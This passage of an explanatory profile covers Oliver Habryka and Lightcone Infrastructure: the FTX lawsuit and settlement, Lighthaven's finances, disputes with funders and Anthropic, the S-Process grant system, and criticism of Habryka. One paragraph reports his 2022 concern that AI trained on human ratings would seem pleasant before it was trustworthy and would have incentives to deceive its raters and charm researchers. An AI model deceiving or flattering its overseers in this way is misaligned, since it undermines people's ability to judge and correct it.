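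Habryka's main defence was that Lightcone had very little left to return. It had spent the money on work FTX wanted done or committed it to contracts, and it ran out of cash after paying for the renovation in early 2023. He asked Open Philanthropy and SFF for money to repay FTX's creditors. Open Philanthropy refused, and SFF gave barely enough to cover existing bills. Effective Ventures, by contrast, had already secured outside funding for its settlement, and Habryka guessed that this funding came from Open Philanthropy.

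Before the suit, Lightcone offered the estate about $700,000 of its roughly $900,000 in assets and cash. Habryka says the estate rejected this without a counter-offer. A commenter calculated that the offer was about 17.5 cents per dollar of grants, and asked whether the deal would also have released CFAR and the company that owned the hotel. If so, the commenter argued, Lightcone's lack of money was a weak reason for the estate to accept so little. Habryka declined to answer because he feared losing the legal privilege that kept his lawyers' advice confidential.

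He disputed the $1 million deposit separately. The title company was due to return it just as FTX was collapsing, but couldn't reach anyone at FTX's usual address and still held the money in 2024. Lightcone had passed on the contact details it had. The estate said its records showed no repayment, which is consistent with this account, but the deposit was a poor basis for a claim against Lightcone if the title company had it all along.

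Habryka says he didn't reply to the estate because he spent months choosing a bankruptcy lawyer, and he recalls that practically every one he interviewed told him to wait. By 2024 he thought waiting had been "kind of a mistake" and that legal advice is a bad excuse for behaving immorally, although he didn't feel much guilt about his own decision.

Habryka also thinks the law is too hard on charities. He suggested that Congress extend a 1998 act, which protects some donations by individuals, to cover corporate gifts. The same commenter pointed out that the act doesn't help when the donor meant to defraud creditors, and that FTX made all of these payments within about eight months of its bankruptcy. Protecting late gifts would encourage owners of a failing company to give its money to causes they like before creditors can get it. The commenter's argument seems right for a case like FTX, in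 which the charity at least got some work done and the victims would otherwise get nothing.

In July 2024, the defence asked the court to dismiss the case (Lever, 2024, *Nonprofit Wants Out Of 'Fatally Flawed' $5M FTX Suit*).

### The Guardian article

The dispute had become much more public a month earlier, on June 16, 2024, when the Guardian published an article by Jason Wilson and Ali Winston headlined "Sam Bankman-Fried funded a group with racist ties. FTX wants its $5m back". They combined the estate's allegations with a report on Manifest, a prediction-market conference that had rented Lighthaven. Several of its billed guests had been accused of racism or had promoted eugenics, including one who had published a paper called "Defending Eugenics".

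Habryka replied that the article contained serious errors, above all the claim that FTX money had helped to buy Lighthaven. The Guardian made corrections and added his denial. Quillette's *Enemies of Free Thought* (2024) called the reporting shabby and described a conference with a lively debate about AI safety, a lecture on derivatives and a night market.

Wilson and Winston's financial claim had a basis in the estate's complaint. In passages that a commenter quoted, the estate alleged that the buyers had paid for the hotel "in part using funds received from FTX Foundation". It made part of this allegation "upon information and belief", a phrase lawyers use for things they suspect but have not yet had the chance to prove. The Guardian's headline did not include that qualification.

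Habryka's denial is credible about the purchase, because Slimrock's loan covered the whole price and the deposit apparently stayed with the title company. The renovation is harder to separate from FTX money, because the FTX Foundation approved $1.5 million for Lightcone's general support in October 2022, and a grant that pays for offices can free other money for building work. The deposit also helped Lightcone secure the deal, even if none of it reached the seller.

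The complaint about Manifest's guests doesn't depend on any of this. An organiser said that Manifest had invited people for their knowledge of prediction markets or AI and had not asked anyone to speak about race. Habryka thought it somewhat fair to criticise the choice of speakers, but unfair to blame the organisers for everyone who had bought one of 600 tickets. He added that Lightcone doesn't endorse its clients and will rent to nearly anyone who pays enough, a policy that later caused a separate dispute over AI companies. But he wasn't entirely neutral about Manifest, which he called great and said he would subsidise.

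### The settlement and its lasting cost

Lightcone had settled by late 2024. In that year's fundraising appeal, *The Lightcone is nothing without its people* (2024), Habryka wrote that Lightcone had returned around half of what FTX gave it and spent another 15% of that amount on legal fees. On grants of $4 million, that would be about $2 million to the estate and $600,000 in legal fees. The estate therefore got nearly three times the offer it had rejected, but a much smaller share than it got from Effective Ventures. The case also took most of Habryka's energy for a year and delayed his plans for a research group modelled on Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, which had closed.

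Lightcone could not pay for the settlement on its own, so Tallinn and an organisation linked to SFF provided $1.7 million, mostly as an advance on later donations. When SFF's evaluators recommend a grant to Lightcone, Tallinn expects to pay only half of it until the withheld halves add up to $1.29 million. For example, if they recommend $400,000, Lightcone receives $200,000 and the other $200,000 counts toward the advance. Recommendations must total $2.58 million to cover the whole advance.

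For its fundraiser for 2026, Lightcone had applied for SFF to match donations at 25%, but the deduction under this arrangement reduced the match to 12.5%, worth up to $325,000.

SFF was already hard to rely on, because around half of its evaluators usually have to sit out decisions about Lightcone, often because they are friends with the staff. Lightcone had also lost its other big funders, FTX and Open Philanthropy. Open Philanthropy's *Lightcone Infrastructure General Support 2023* (2023) records $2.96 million over two years, including a $370,000 "exit grant" for work other than LessWrong. Good Ventures later stopped accepting recommendations to fund Lightcone at all. In *The Lightcone is nothing without its people*, Habryka estimated very roughly that only a sixth of the funding available in 2022 remained, because FTX and Open Philanthropy had accounted for two thirds of it and the advance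 took half of SFF's third.

Lightcone survived by cutting its annual budget from $8 million to $3 million and turning to individual donors. Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, and Jed McCaleb, a cryptocurrency entrepreneur, each gave $1 million in 2023. Smaller donors can have their names put on parts of the campus. Naming a bench or something similar cost $2,000 in 2024, and the northwest gardens became the Drethelin Gardens after a gift of $150,000.

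### The 2025 accounts

Habryka publishes unusually detailed figures with his appeals. He gave these for 2025:

| | Amount |
|---|---|
| Lighthaven's costs, including $1 million in interest | $3.6 million |
| Lighthaven's revenue | $3.2 million |
| Lighthaven's shortfall | $0.4 million |
| Net cost of LessWrong and other projects | $1.7 million |
| Interest deferred from 2024 | $1.0 million |
| Total needed from donations | $3.1 million |

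Lighthaven came close to paying for itself in 2025. A year earlier, Habryka had forecast revenue and costs of $2.6 million each, but revenue was $600,000 higher and costs were $1 million higher. In 2024, revenue and upkeep had also exceeded his projections, by $800,000 each, so the loss matched his forecast. About $300,000 of the 2025 costs was property tax, which Lightcone will get back if its application for an exemption succeeds.

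Lightcone came closer to missing the deferred interest payment. It had sought $3 million in its previous fundraiser but raised just over $2 million. It was preparing to borrow against a building it owns next door when grants arrived in mid-2025 from SFF and the EA Infrastructure Fund, another effective altruism funder.

LessWrong is cheap by comparison. In late 2024 Habryka estimated that its servers cost about $120,000 a year and the labour of the roughly four people working on it about $800,000. Some donors have therefore worried that the cost of the campus could bring down the website. A defender of the arrangement said that a profitable Lighthaven could one day subsidise LessWrong, but conceded that a venue has large costs that are hard to avoid, so one bad year could endanger both.

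Lighthaven also relied heavily on MATS, a training programme for AI safety researchers, which booked the campus for five months of 2025 and paid about $1.2 million, more than a third of the revenue. MATS was moving its summer programme to its own building. Habryka expects the move to help in the long run, because MATS paid less per day than almost any other client, but for 2026 he predicted only $100,000 to $200,000 in extra revenue.

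When Habryka launched the appeal for 2026, Lightcone had less than a month's money in the bank. It needed about $2 million to carry on as before and hoped for $3 million. With $1.4 million it could survive by mortgaging the building next door, which would add about $70,000 a year in interest and probably reduce Lighthaven's income. With less, Habryka expected to shut Lightcone down, sell the campus and find somewhere safe for LessWrong's archive. He thought a hotel buyer might pay $15 million for the campus, which would leave about $5 million of Tallinn's loan unpaid.

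By June 2026, Lightcone Infrastructure's donation page showed $1,457,155 raised, just over the amount it needed to survive and well short of its $2 million goal. The page may not count donations made by other routes, and Lightcone had felt secure enough to start hiring in January.

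## What does Habryka argue about AI risk, AI companies and funders?

Habryka thinks that advanced AI could cause human extinction and that humanity's chances are better if such AI arrives later. In October 2022 he wrote that people worried about AI risk should try to delay AI development, even if this brings them into conflict with the companies building it. In late 2025 he expected AI to become a big deal "probably reasonably soon". He gave no date or probability for catastrophe in either statement.

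In 2022, Habryka worried largely that AI systems would seem safe before they were. Companies train chatbots partly by having people rate answers and rewarding the kinds the raters prefer. Habryka expected this to make models pleasant long before they were trustworthy, so fewer people would take the danger seriously. Pleasant models would also sell, and the money would speed up research. More capable models would then have a strong incentive to deceive their raters. He thought AI might soon charm company executives and safety researchers just by picking up the manners of trustworthy people. He didn't consider that a catastrophe in itself, but he thought it would make the research harder to stop later.

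He has since put more weight on politics. In late 2025 he listed what he considered LessWrong's worst predictions, and one was that people should solve alignment rather than try to avoid building superintelligence for a long while. In 2026 he discussed his plans with Austin Chen, who runs the charity funding platform Manifund. He described a route to safety that starts with people staying honest about how hard alignment is. Their honesty would make advocacy possible at a crucial moment, the advocacy would lead to legislation, and the legislation would make international cooperation possible. Chen warns that the AI-edited transcript sometimes distorts what the speakers meant, so the gist of these remarks is more reliable than the wording.

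Habryka supports *AI 2027*, whose website Lightcone built. He values the scenario because it is concrete, and he expects the future to look more like it than like any other story he has read. The risk of such a concrete scenario is that readers remember the dates better than the reasoning and dismiss both when the dates pass. Habryka himself thinks the timelines are too short and some of the forecasting models too complicated for even their authors to understand. He also calls the scenario's picture of the alignment problem "hilariously over-optimistic", because in one ending humanity suddenly has a superintelligence that does what people want. MIRI's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* is closer to his own views.

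### Closing the Lightcone Offices

By 2023, Habryka feared that he had helped to speed up AI. The Lightcone Offices had opened in August 2021, and he estimated that 500 to 600 people had used them, including guests. In messages reproduced in *Shutting Down the Lightcone Offices*, he said he had built the offices assuming that the effective altruists, rationalists and alignment researchers around him were roughly on track to solve the world's most important problems. On that assumption, it was good to help almost any of them grow. He had doubted this for a while, and FTX's collapse made him doubt it much more.

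Habryka thought these communities' ideas had played a substantial part in the founding of DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic. People who worried about AI also seemed responsible for a surprising share of the progress in building it. Warnings about powerful AI had made many listeners want to build it first. He said he would feel better about a world in which none of the three companies existed, though he was quite uncertain.

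Over the previous year, Habryka's colleague Ben Pace had mostly admitted people because they were in good standing with the movement or its big funders. He no longer thought such standing was a sign of good work or good character. He remembered one newcomer who was looking for "the next Eliezer Yudkowsky" but acknowledged knowing little about Yudkowsky.

Habryka also suspected his own motives. He disliked that his surroundings were becoming more professional, and he knew that people in that position often invent grand reasons for preferring the old days. One commenter agreed with closing the offices but thought Habryka and Pace had been a massive force for good. The community plausibly influenced the companies' founders, but showing that it brought powerful AI closer would require knowing what those founders and their investors would have done otherwise.

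A reader later asked why Lightcone had closed its offices because they might be harmful, then made Lighthaven a priority. Habryka answered that Lighthaven charges most of its users, so people have less reason to flatter the staff. He added that Lighthaven's events bring in more outsiders and that it has only 10 to 20 permanent residents, including the team, whereas over 100 people had more or less permanent access to the offices. These differences should help reduce flattery and insularity, but they do less to address the fear of speeding up AI, since paying clients can speed it up too.

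### Anthropic's hidden agreements

Habryka has expressed his distrust of AI companies most clearly in writing about Anthropic. In 2023 he summarised its plan as doing a lot of research on more capable AI to have a say when AI becomes dangerous, and then being more careful than everyone else. He didn't think the plan was doomed, but he thought it depended on the character of Anthropic's leaders, which he felt only slightly better able to judge than that of FTX's leaders. Without trust in Anthropic's leaders, he saw the company as one more competitor in an arms race.

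In mid-2024 Habryka reported, citing private information, that Anthropic had asked at least some employees to promise never to criticise it or reveal the promise. OpenAI had recently been criticised for similar agreements. Habryka said he knew of no case in which Anthropic had threatened, as OpenAI had, to withhold shares that staff had already earned. One former and one current Anthropic employee replied that they had signed no such agreement.

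Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, replied in a comment collected in *All of Sam McCandlish's Comments + Replies*. He confirmed that Anthropic had included non-disparagement terms by default in severance agreements and in some employment contracts outside the United States. He said the company had been removing them since June 1 because they conflicted with its mission. Anyone who had signed such terms was now free to disclose that, and Anthropic would not enforce them against people raising safety concerns. He said the company regretted that "some previous agreements were unclear" about whether people could mention them.

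Habryka said that, as far as he could tell, that last remark was "a straightforward lie", because the agreements he had seen clearly forbade any mention of the promise. McCandlish then said he was not claiming that Anthropic had never offered a confidential agreement. Neel Nanda, the interpretability researcher, wrote that Anthropic had released him from his own concealed agreement, which settles the main question in Habryka's favour.

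It is less clear whether McCandlish lied. Some agreements could have been vague while others were explicit, but his wording would have misled anyone who didn't know about the explicit ones. Another commenter had been given two severance templates for a startup, one from a leading investor and one from a leading law firm, and each contained both clauses. So Anthropic may have copied standard terms without much thought, which is a milder fault than setting out to silence departing employees.

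### The case for working with the companies

Some of Habryka's critics think safety researchers do more good inside or alongside AI companies. Two arguments in the debate over *Shutting Down the Lightcone Offices* were that Anthropic needs state-of-the-art models to do alignment research on, and that building them gives it legitimacy with rival companies and so some influence over them. A commenter added that findings from experiments on AI systems carry over to new situations surprisingly well, which would make the companies' practical research valuable for safety. McCandlish described Anthropic's purpose as starting "a race to the top", in which its safety practices push competitors to improve theirs.

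Habryka told Chen that people overestimate how directly such work solves the problem. A researcher may raise a model's score on an alignment benchmark, but Habryka doesn't think the benchmarks track the failures most likely to matter. He expects most staff at AI companies to have their main effect through culture, by making colleagues less likely to deceive themselves about how hard alignment is. That effect, like everyone else's work, depends on advocacy and legislation.

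This argument concerns how people in companies help and doesn't settle whether they do. An engineer who keeps a leading company honest might still achieve more than an outsider. Habryka also doesn't dismiss all company research. In 2024 he named DeepMind's alignment team among the groups he was grateful for.

He then argued that LessWrong contributes at least as directly to good outcomes as most safety research does, because research has to reach readers and much of it does so through the site. That is a fair answer to people who treat infrastructure as secondary. But the site also needs research worth reading, so the same argument would equally show that research contributes at least as directly as the site.

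### The break with Good Ventures

Good Ventures, the foundation of Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna, announced in June 2024 that it would stop funding several small areas, which together made up less than 5% of its annual grants. The foundation's leaders wrote that they had spread themselves too thin, that the decision did not reflect the value of the work, and that Open Philanthropy's staff had not made it. *Has your organisation lost funding due to the Good Ventures funding shift?* (2024) notes that neither organisation published a list of the areas. Commenters pieced together a partial list that included wild animal and invertebrate welfare, and "digital minds", the study of whether AI systems could have interests that matter morally.

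AI safety remained a priority for Good Ventures, but Open Philanthropy could no longer recommend grants to Lightcone. In the EA Forum discussion of *An update from Good Ventures* (2024), Habryka therefore described the policy as a blacklist of certain methods, associations and conclusions. Moskovitz replied that he couldn't know every grantee, so he had needed "broad strokes" to get rid of the areas that caused trouble.

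Part of the break dates from about 14 months before the discussion, when Open Philanthropy told Lightcone that it would fund only LessWrong. Habryka says this came after six months of delays and before anyone had asked what the other projects would cost.

Moskovitz objected when people reduced his reasons to public relations. Each unusual grant also used up energy, attention and political influence, which he wanted to keep for causes he felt sure about. He worried that work on digital minds would make people think AI safety was about conscious robots. He agreed that digital minds deserve moral concern, but hoped that another funder would pay for the work and defend it. He had also disagreed with the results of past grants too often to trust Open Philanthropy's judgement by default.

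Moskovitz also complained about the rationalist habit of judging an idea separately from the person who holds it. He thought this had become a purity test that welcomed people with fringe opinions as long as at least one of their opinions was true and unpopular. Habryka answered that the community is very selective about whom it respects, and asked Moskovitz to judge Lightcone by its effect on AI risk.

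Habryka argues more broadly that a community can't think clearly about AI if its members must first ask how a conclusion will make their funder look. He had already seen this pressure by 2022, when he wrote that several influential people had asked him to delete LessWrong posts or threaten their writers. The posts were about OpenAI's attitude to alignment, wiping out malaria with genetic engineering, and enhancing human intelligence. None of these people had first argued against the posts in public. He also thought that strange ideas had attracted Tallinn, Buterin and McCaleb as donors, so dropping such ideas could reduce the movement's funding as well as make it less honest.

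Habryka suggested that Moskovitz could give the money away without defending every grant, since the public lets billionaires buy yachts without much explanation. But the public evidently sees grants, unlike yachts, as political acts, and Moskovitz had a good counterexample. In 2019, Good Ventures made a grant to a group that later supported Chesa Boudin, San Francisco's controversial district attorney, in unrelated work. Many people in the city still blamed Moskovitz for supporting Boudin, though Moskovitz hadn't voted for him.

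That makes caution reasonable for Moskovitz, but his caution still affects everyone else. He accepted Habryka's report that Moskovitz's decisions were having a chilling effect and said he would try to reduce it. He also said he regretted that Open Philanthropy might have discouraged Habryka from finding other funders. Both agreed that the field needed more funders. Habryka still thought that the overall effect of Open Philanthropy and Good Ventures on the world was "quite bad", and he expected the vast majority of readers to disagree.

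In October 2025 Open Philanthropy's chief executive announced that Good Ventures would consider a wider range of grants case by case, including some for right-of-centre AI policy and research on humanity's long-term future. Habryka wrote soon afterwards that Lightcone still seemed to be on a blacklist.

### The S-Process

Habryka thinks large donors, however well-meaning, are too busy to judge grants themselves, so they must entrust large sums to an adviser whose results are hard to check. Open Philanthropy, now Coefficient Giving, grew out of GiveWell, a charity evaluator that earned donors' trust by publishing its reasoning. He complains that Coefficient Giving now rarely publishes its own.

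His alternative is the S-Process, short for simulation process, which Lightcone built with SFF. It works in stages:

1. Evaluators read the applications and judge how much good each further dollar would do at each group. This gives an order of spending, such as the first $10,000 to one group and the next $10,000 to another.
2. Funders look at the evaluators' reasoning and choose how to divide their money among them.
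3. The software follows each evaluator's order and shows which grants would result. If others have already given a group as much as an evaluator wanted it to have, that evaluator's money moves to the next choice.
4. Funders see what another million dollars would pay for, then decide how much to give, which can be nothing.

Suppose a funder releases money to two evaluators, Ana and Carl, in alternating portions of $50,000. Both want the first $100,000 to go to group X. After that, Ana prefers Y and Carl prefers Z. If the funder releases $200,000, Ana and Carl each give $50,000 to X, then Ana gives $50,000 to Y and Carl gives $50,000 to Z.

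Carl could get more money to Z by hiding his support for X. Ana would then spend her whole $100,000 on X, Carl would spend his on Z, and Y would get nothing. Habryka wants funders to move last partly so that they can catch this.

In the same example, suppose Carl has to recuse himself from evaluating X because he is a friend of its staff. If the funder releases only $100,000, X and Z then get $50,000 each, whereas X would otherwise have received all of it. If the funder releases $200,000, Ana's second portion makes up the money X lost. Recusals like those Lightcone faces at SFF therefore hurt most when money is short.

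By late 2024, SFF, the Future of Life Institute (another funder of work on AI risk) and Lightcone's own Lightspeed Grants had used the system to distribute more than $100 million over five years. Habryka's best guess is that it roughly doubled the good done per dollar, and he is more confident that the gain was at least 20% to 30%. Both figures are his own estimates, and Lightcone helped build the system and has received money through it.

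Lightspeed Grants was supposed to bring in funders besides Tallinn, but Habryka largely stopped developing it after Open Philanthropy refused to fund the work. A commenter thought it natural for Tallinn to pay, since the system helped him give away his own money. Habryka agreed that this view was not crazy, but said that years of discouragement from people in and around Open Philanthropy had done more damage than the refusal. He remains a manager of the Long-Term Future Fund, which makes grants to reduce existential risk. In 2025 Lightcone took in the AI Risk Mitigation Fund, which members of the Long-Term Future Fund had set up.

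By 2026 he was unhappy with SFF too. He told Chen that it makes every evaluator read every application, runs only one main round a year, and requires applicants to fill in several overlapping forms. Chen, who had applied to SFF, called its application process the most complicated he had ever seen, though he liked that its grants come without restrictions.

Habryka's biggest complaint was that SFF had suddenly stopped giving advocacy groups speculation grants, which selected people can make quickly between rounds. He guessed that this delayed between $3 million and $10 million for about 25 organisations. He also said that SFF had recently decided to permanently ban anyone who seemed to advocate violence, or who told a joke in which a fictional character advocated it. This was the same fear of association he had criticised in Moskovitz, and SFF was the funder he relied on most.

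He planned a new platform with specialised evaluators and quarterly rounds, starting with about $10 million in August 2026. He expected to move to monthly rounds as AI progress sped up. Lightcone Commons follows the plan's central idea of letting donors wait before they commit money.

The design reduces the trust a donor needs, because several evaluators show their reasoning and none controls the whole sum. But a donor too busy to read the reasoning must still judge whom to believe, and will probably ask a friend or an adviser.

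### Money from Anthropic's staff

The new platform's most obvious customers are employees of Anthropic, a company Habryka trusts little. In late 2025 he gave Anthropic a 35% chance of going public in 2026. The company had also promised to match some early employees' donations three to one. He thought its staff might be trying to give away more than $5 billion a year by the end of 2026 and more than $20 billion a year by the end of 2027, although he expected only about half of that money to reach charities.

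He expected these donors to rely heavily on Longview, which advises wealthy people on their giving. He told Chen that many effective altruists were recommending Longview too warmly because they feared the money would otherwise never go to charity, and he called this "kind of a con". He predicted that many Anthropic donors would feel burned within a year or two, when they learned that advisers had hidden unusual grants from them. Chen mostly agreed with his criticism of funders. But Habryka gave no example of a grant Longview had hidden, and he was building a competitor to Longview.

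Habryka admits that Lightcone's hostility to AI companies makes it an awkward choice to distribute their employees' money. He was considering the job because he didn't expect anyone else to do it well. In the same conversation he warned Chen that people who had done harm by starting AI companies would resist any attempt to hold them accountable. If Lightcone comes to depend on donors from Anthropic, it will have its own reason to avoid offending them.

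### Samin's case against donating

Mikhail Samin argued in *Sharing information about Lightcone Infrastructure* (November 2025) that Habryka's conduct did not match his stated aims. Samin had donated to Lightcone and was about to spend a month at Lighthaven as an Inkhaven resident. His first complaint was that the campus had hosted an event where Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, spoke. Commenters identified the event as the Progress Conference. Habryka had also said that Lightcone would rent the campus, perhaps at a higher price, to AI companies recruiting staff to build more capable systems.

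Both sides accept these facts but disagree about whether donors should mind. Samin pointed out that Lighthaven's website promises events that "improve humanity's long-term trajectory", and said he knew people who regretted donating after learning of the policy. When pressed, he said he was relying on two people. Habryka was sure that almost all donors would accept a small benefit to an AI company in return for enough money to do good elsewhere.

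Habryka said the surcharge might raise the price to three or four times Lightcone's usual cost, or more, and that at a high enough price the company would lose more than it gained. A commenter pointed out that a company will pay only if it expects to benefit overall. Habryka's stronger argument was that Lightcone could do more good with the money than the event did harm. Another commenter remembered Habryka originally suggesting a much smaller surcharge.

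Habryka defended Altman's visit by saying that he wants Lighthaven to host conversations among people he thinks are causing harm, and that he thinks it is good to invite Altman to events like the Progress Conference. One reader thought less of Lightcone for this, because Altman could exploit a room full of trusting people. Another was glad of the visit because Altman might still listen to safety advocates. Habryka's position fits his preference for open argument, but it is hard to reconcile with his view that the community should make life uncomfortable for people who build dangerous AI.

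Samin's second complaint was about how Habryka handled information Samin had given him. Samin had told him about the plans of an unnamed third party, hoping the two would work together. Afterwards he asked Habryka to use the information only for that purpose. A week later Habryka answered, "Lol, no, that's not how telling me things works". He said he wouldn't make the information public but would consider it in his own plans, and that he had already told some people. Samin concluded that Habryka puts personal conflicts above shared goals.

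Habryka says he keeps a secret after the fact if he would have agreed to keep it beforehand. He understood Samin to be asking for a much broader promise than secrecy, which was never to act on the information in a way that hurt the third party. He doubted that anyone could keep such a promise, since people can't plan as if they had forgotten what they know. For example, he said he might tell investigators at the Centre for Effective Altruism about the plans if they were already looking into the third party's conduct.

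Samin concedes that, as far as he knows, Habryka never used the information against anyone. Habryka later said he would have kept the matter private in exchange for an apology and a small favour, and Samin replied that this would have worked. Outsiders can't judge whether Habryka's dislike of the third party was a grudge or a justified concern, because neither man has said who it was.

One commenter who had been in several conflicts with Habryka considered him safe to work with, and noted that Samin had felt able to publish his criticism while living at Habryka's venue. Another commenter became slightly more careful about speaking in front of him. Habryka believes that confidentiality caused many of the worst failures around him, but he also protects sources, and has refused to answer questions that might have identified his informants on Anthropic.

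Samin also argued that LessWrong costs far less to run than Lightcone spends. Habryka replied that even a skeleton crew would cost at least $300,000 a year and that most of Lightcone's spending goes to LessWrong. The second claim can be true only if Lighthaven's income is subtracted from its costs, because its gross costs are much larger than LessWrong's.

Habryka quarrelled publicly with Scott Alexander in 2026, and Chen told him that year that the quarrel seemed "really dumb". Habryka replied that the community must be able to say that powerful people are making the world worse, even if this scares some of them away. He was also very confident that he would look back on most of what he had done in this area in recent years and think he had been an idiot, but he didn't yet know which parts he had got wrong.
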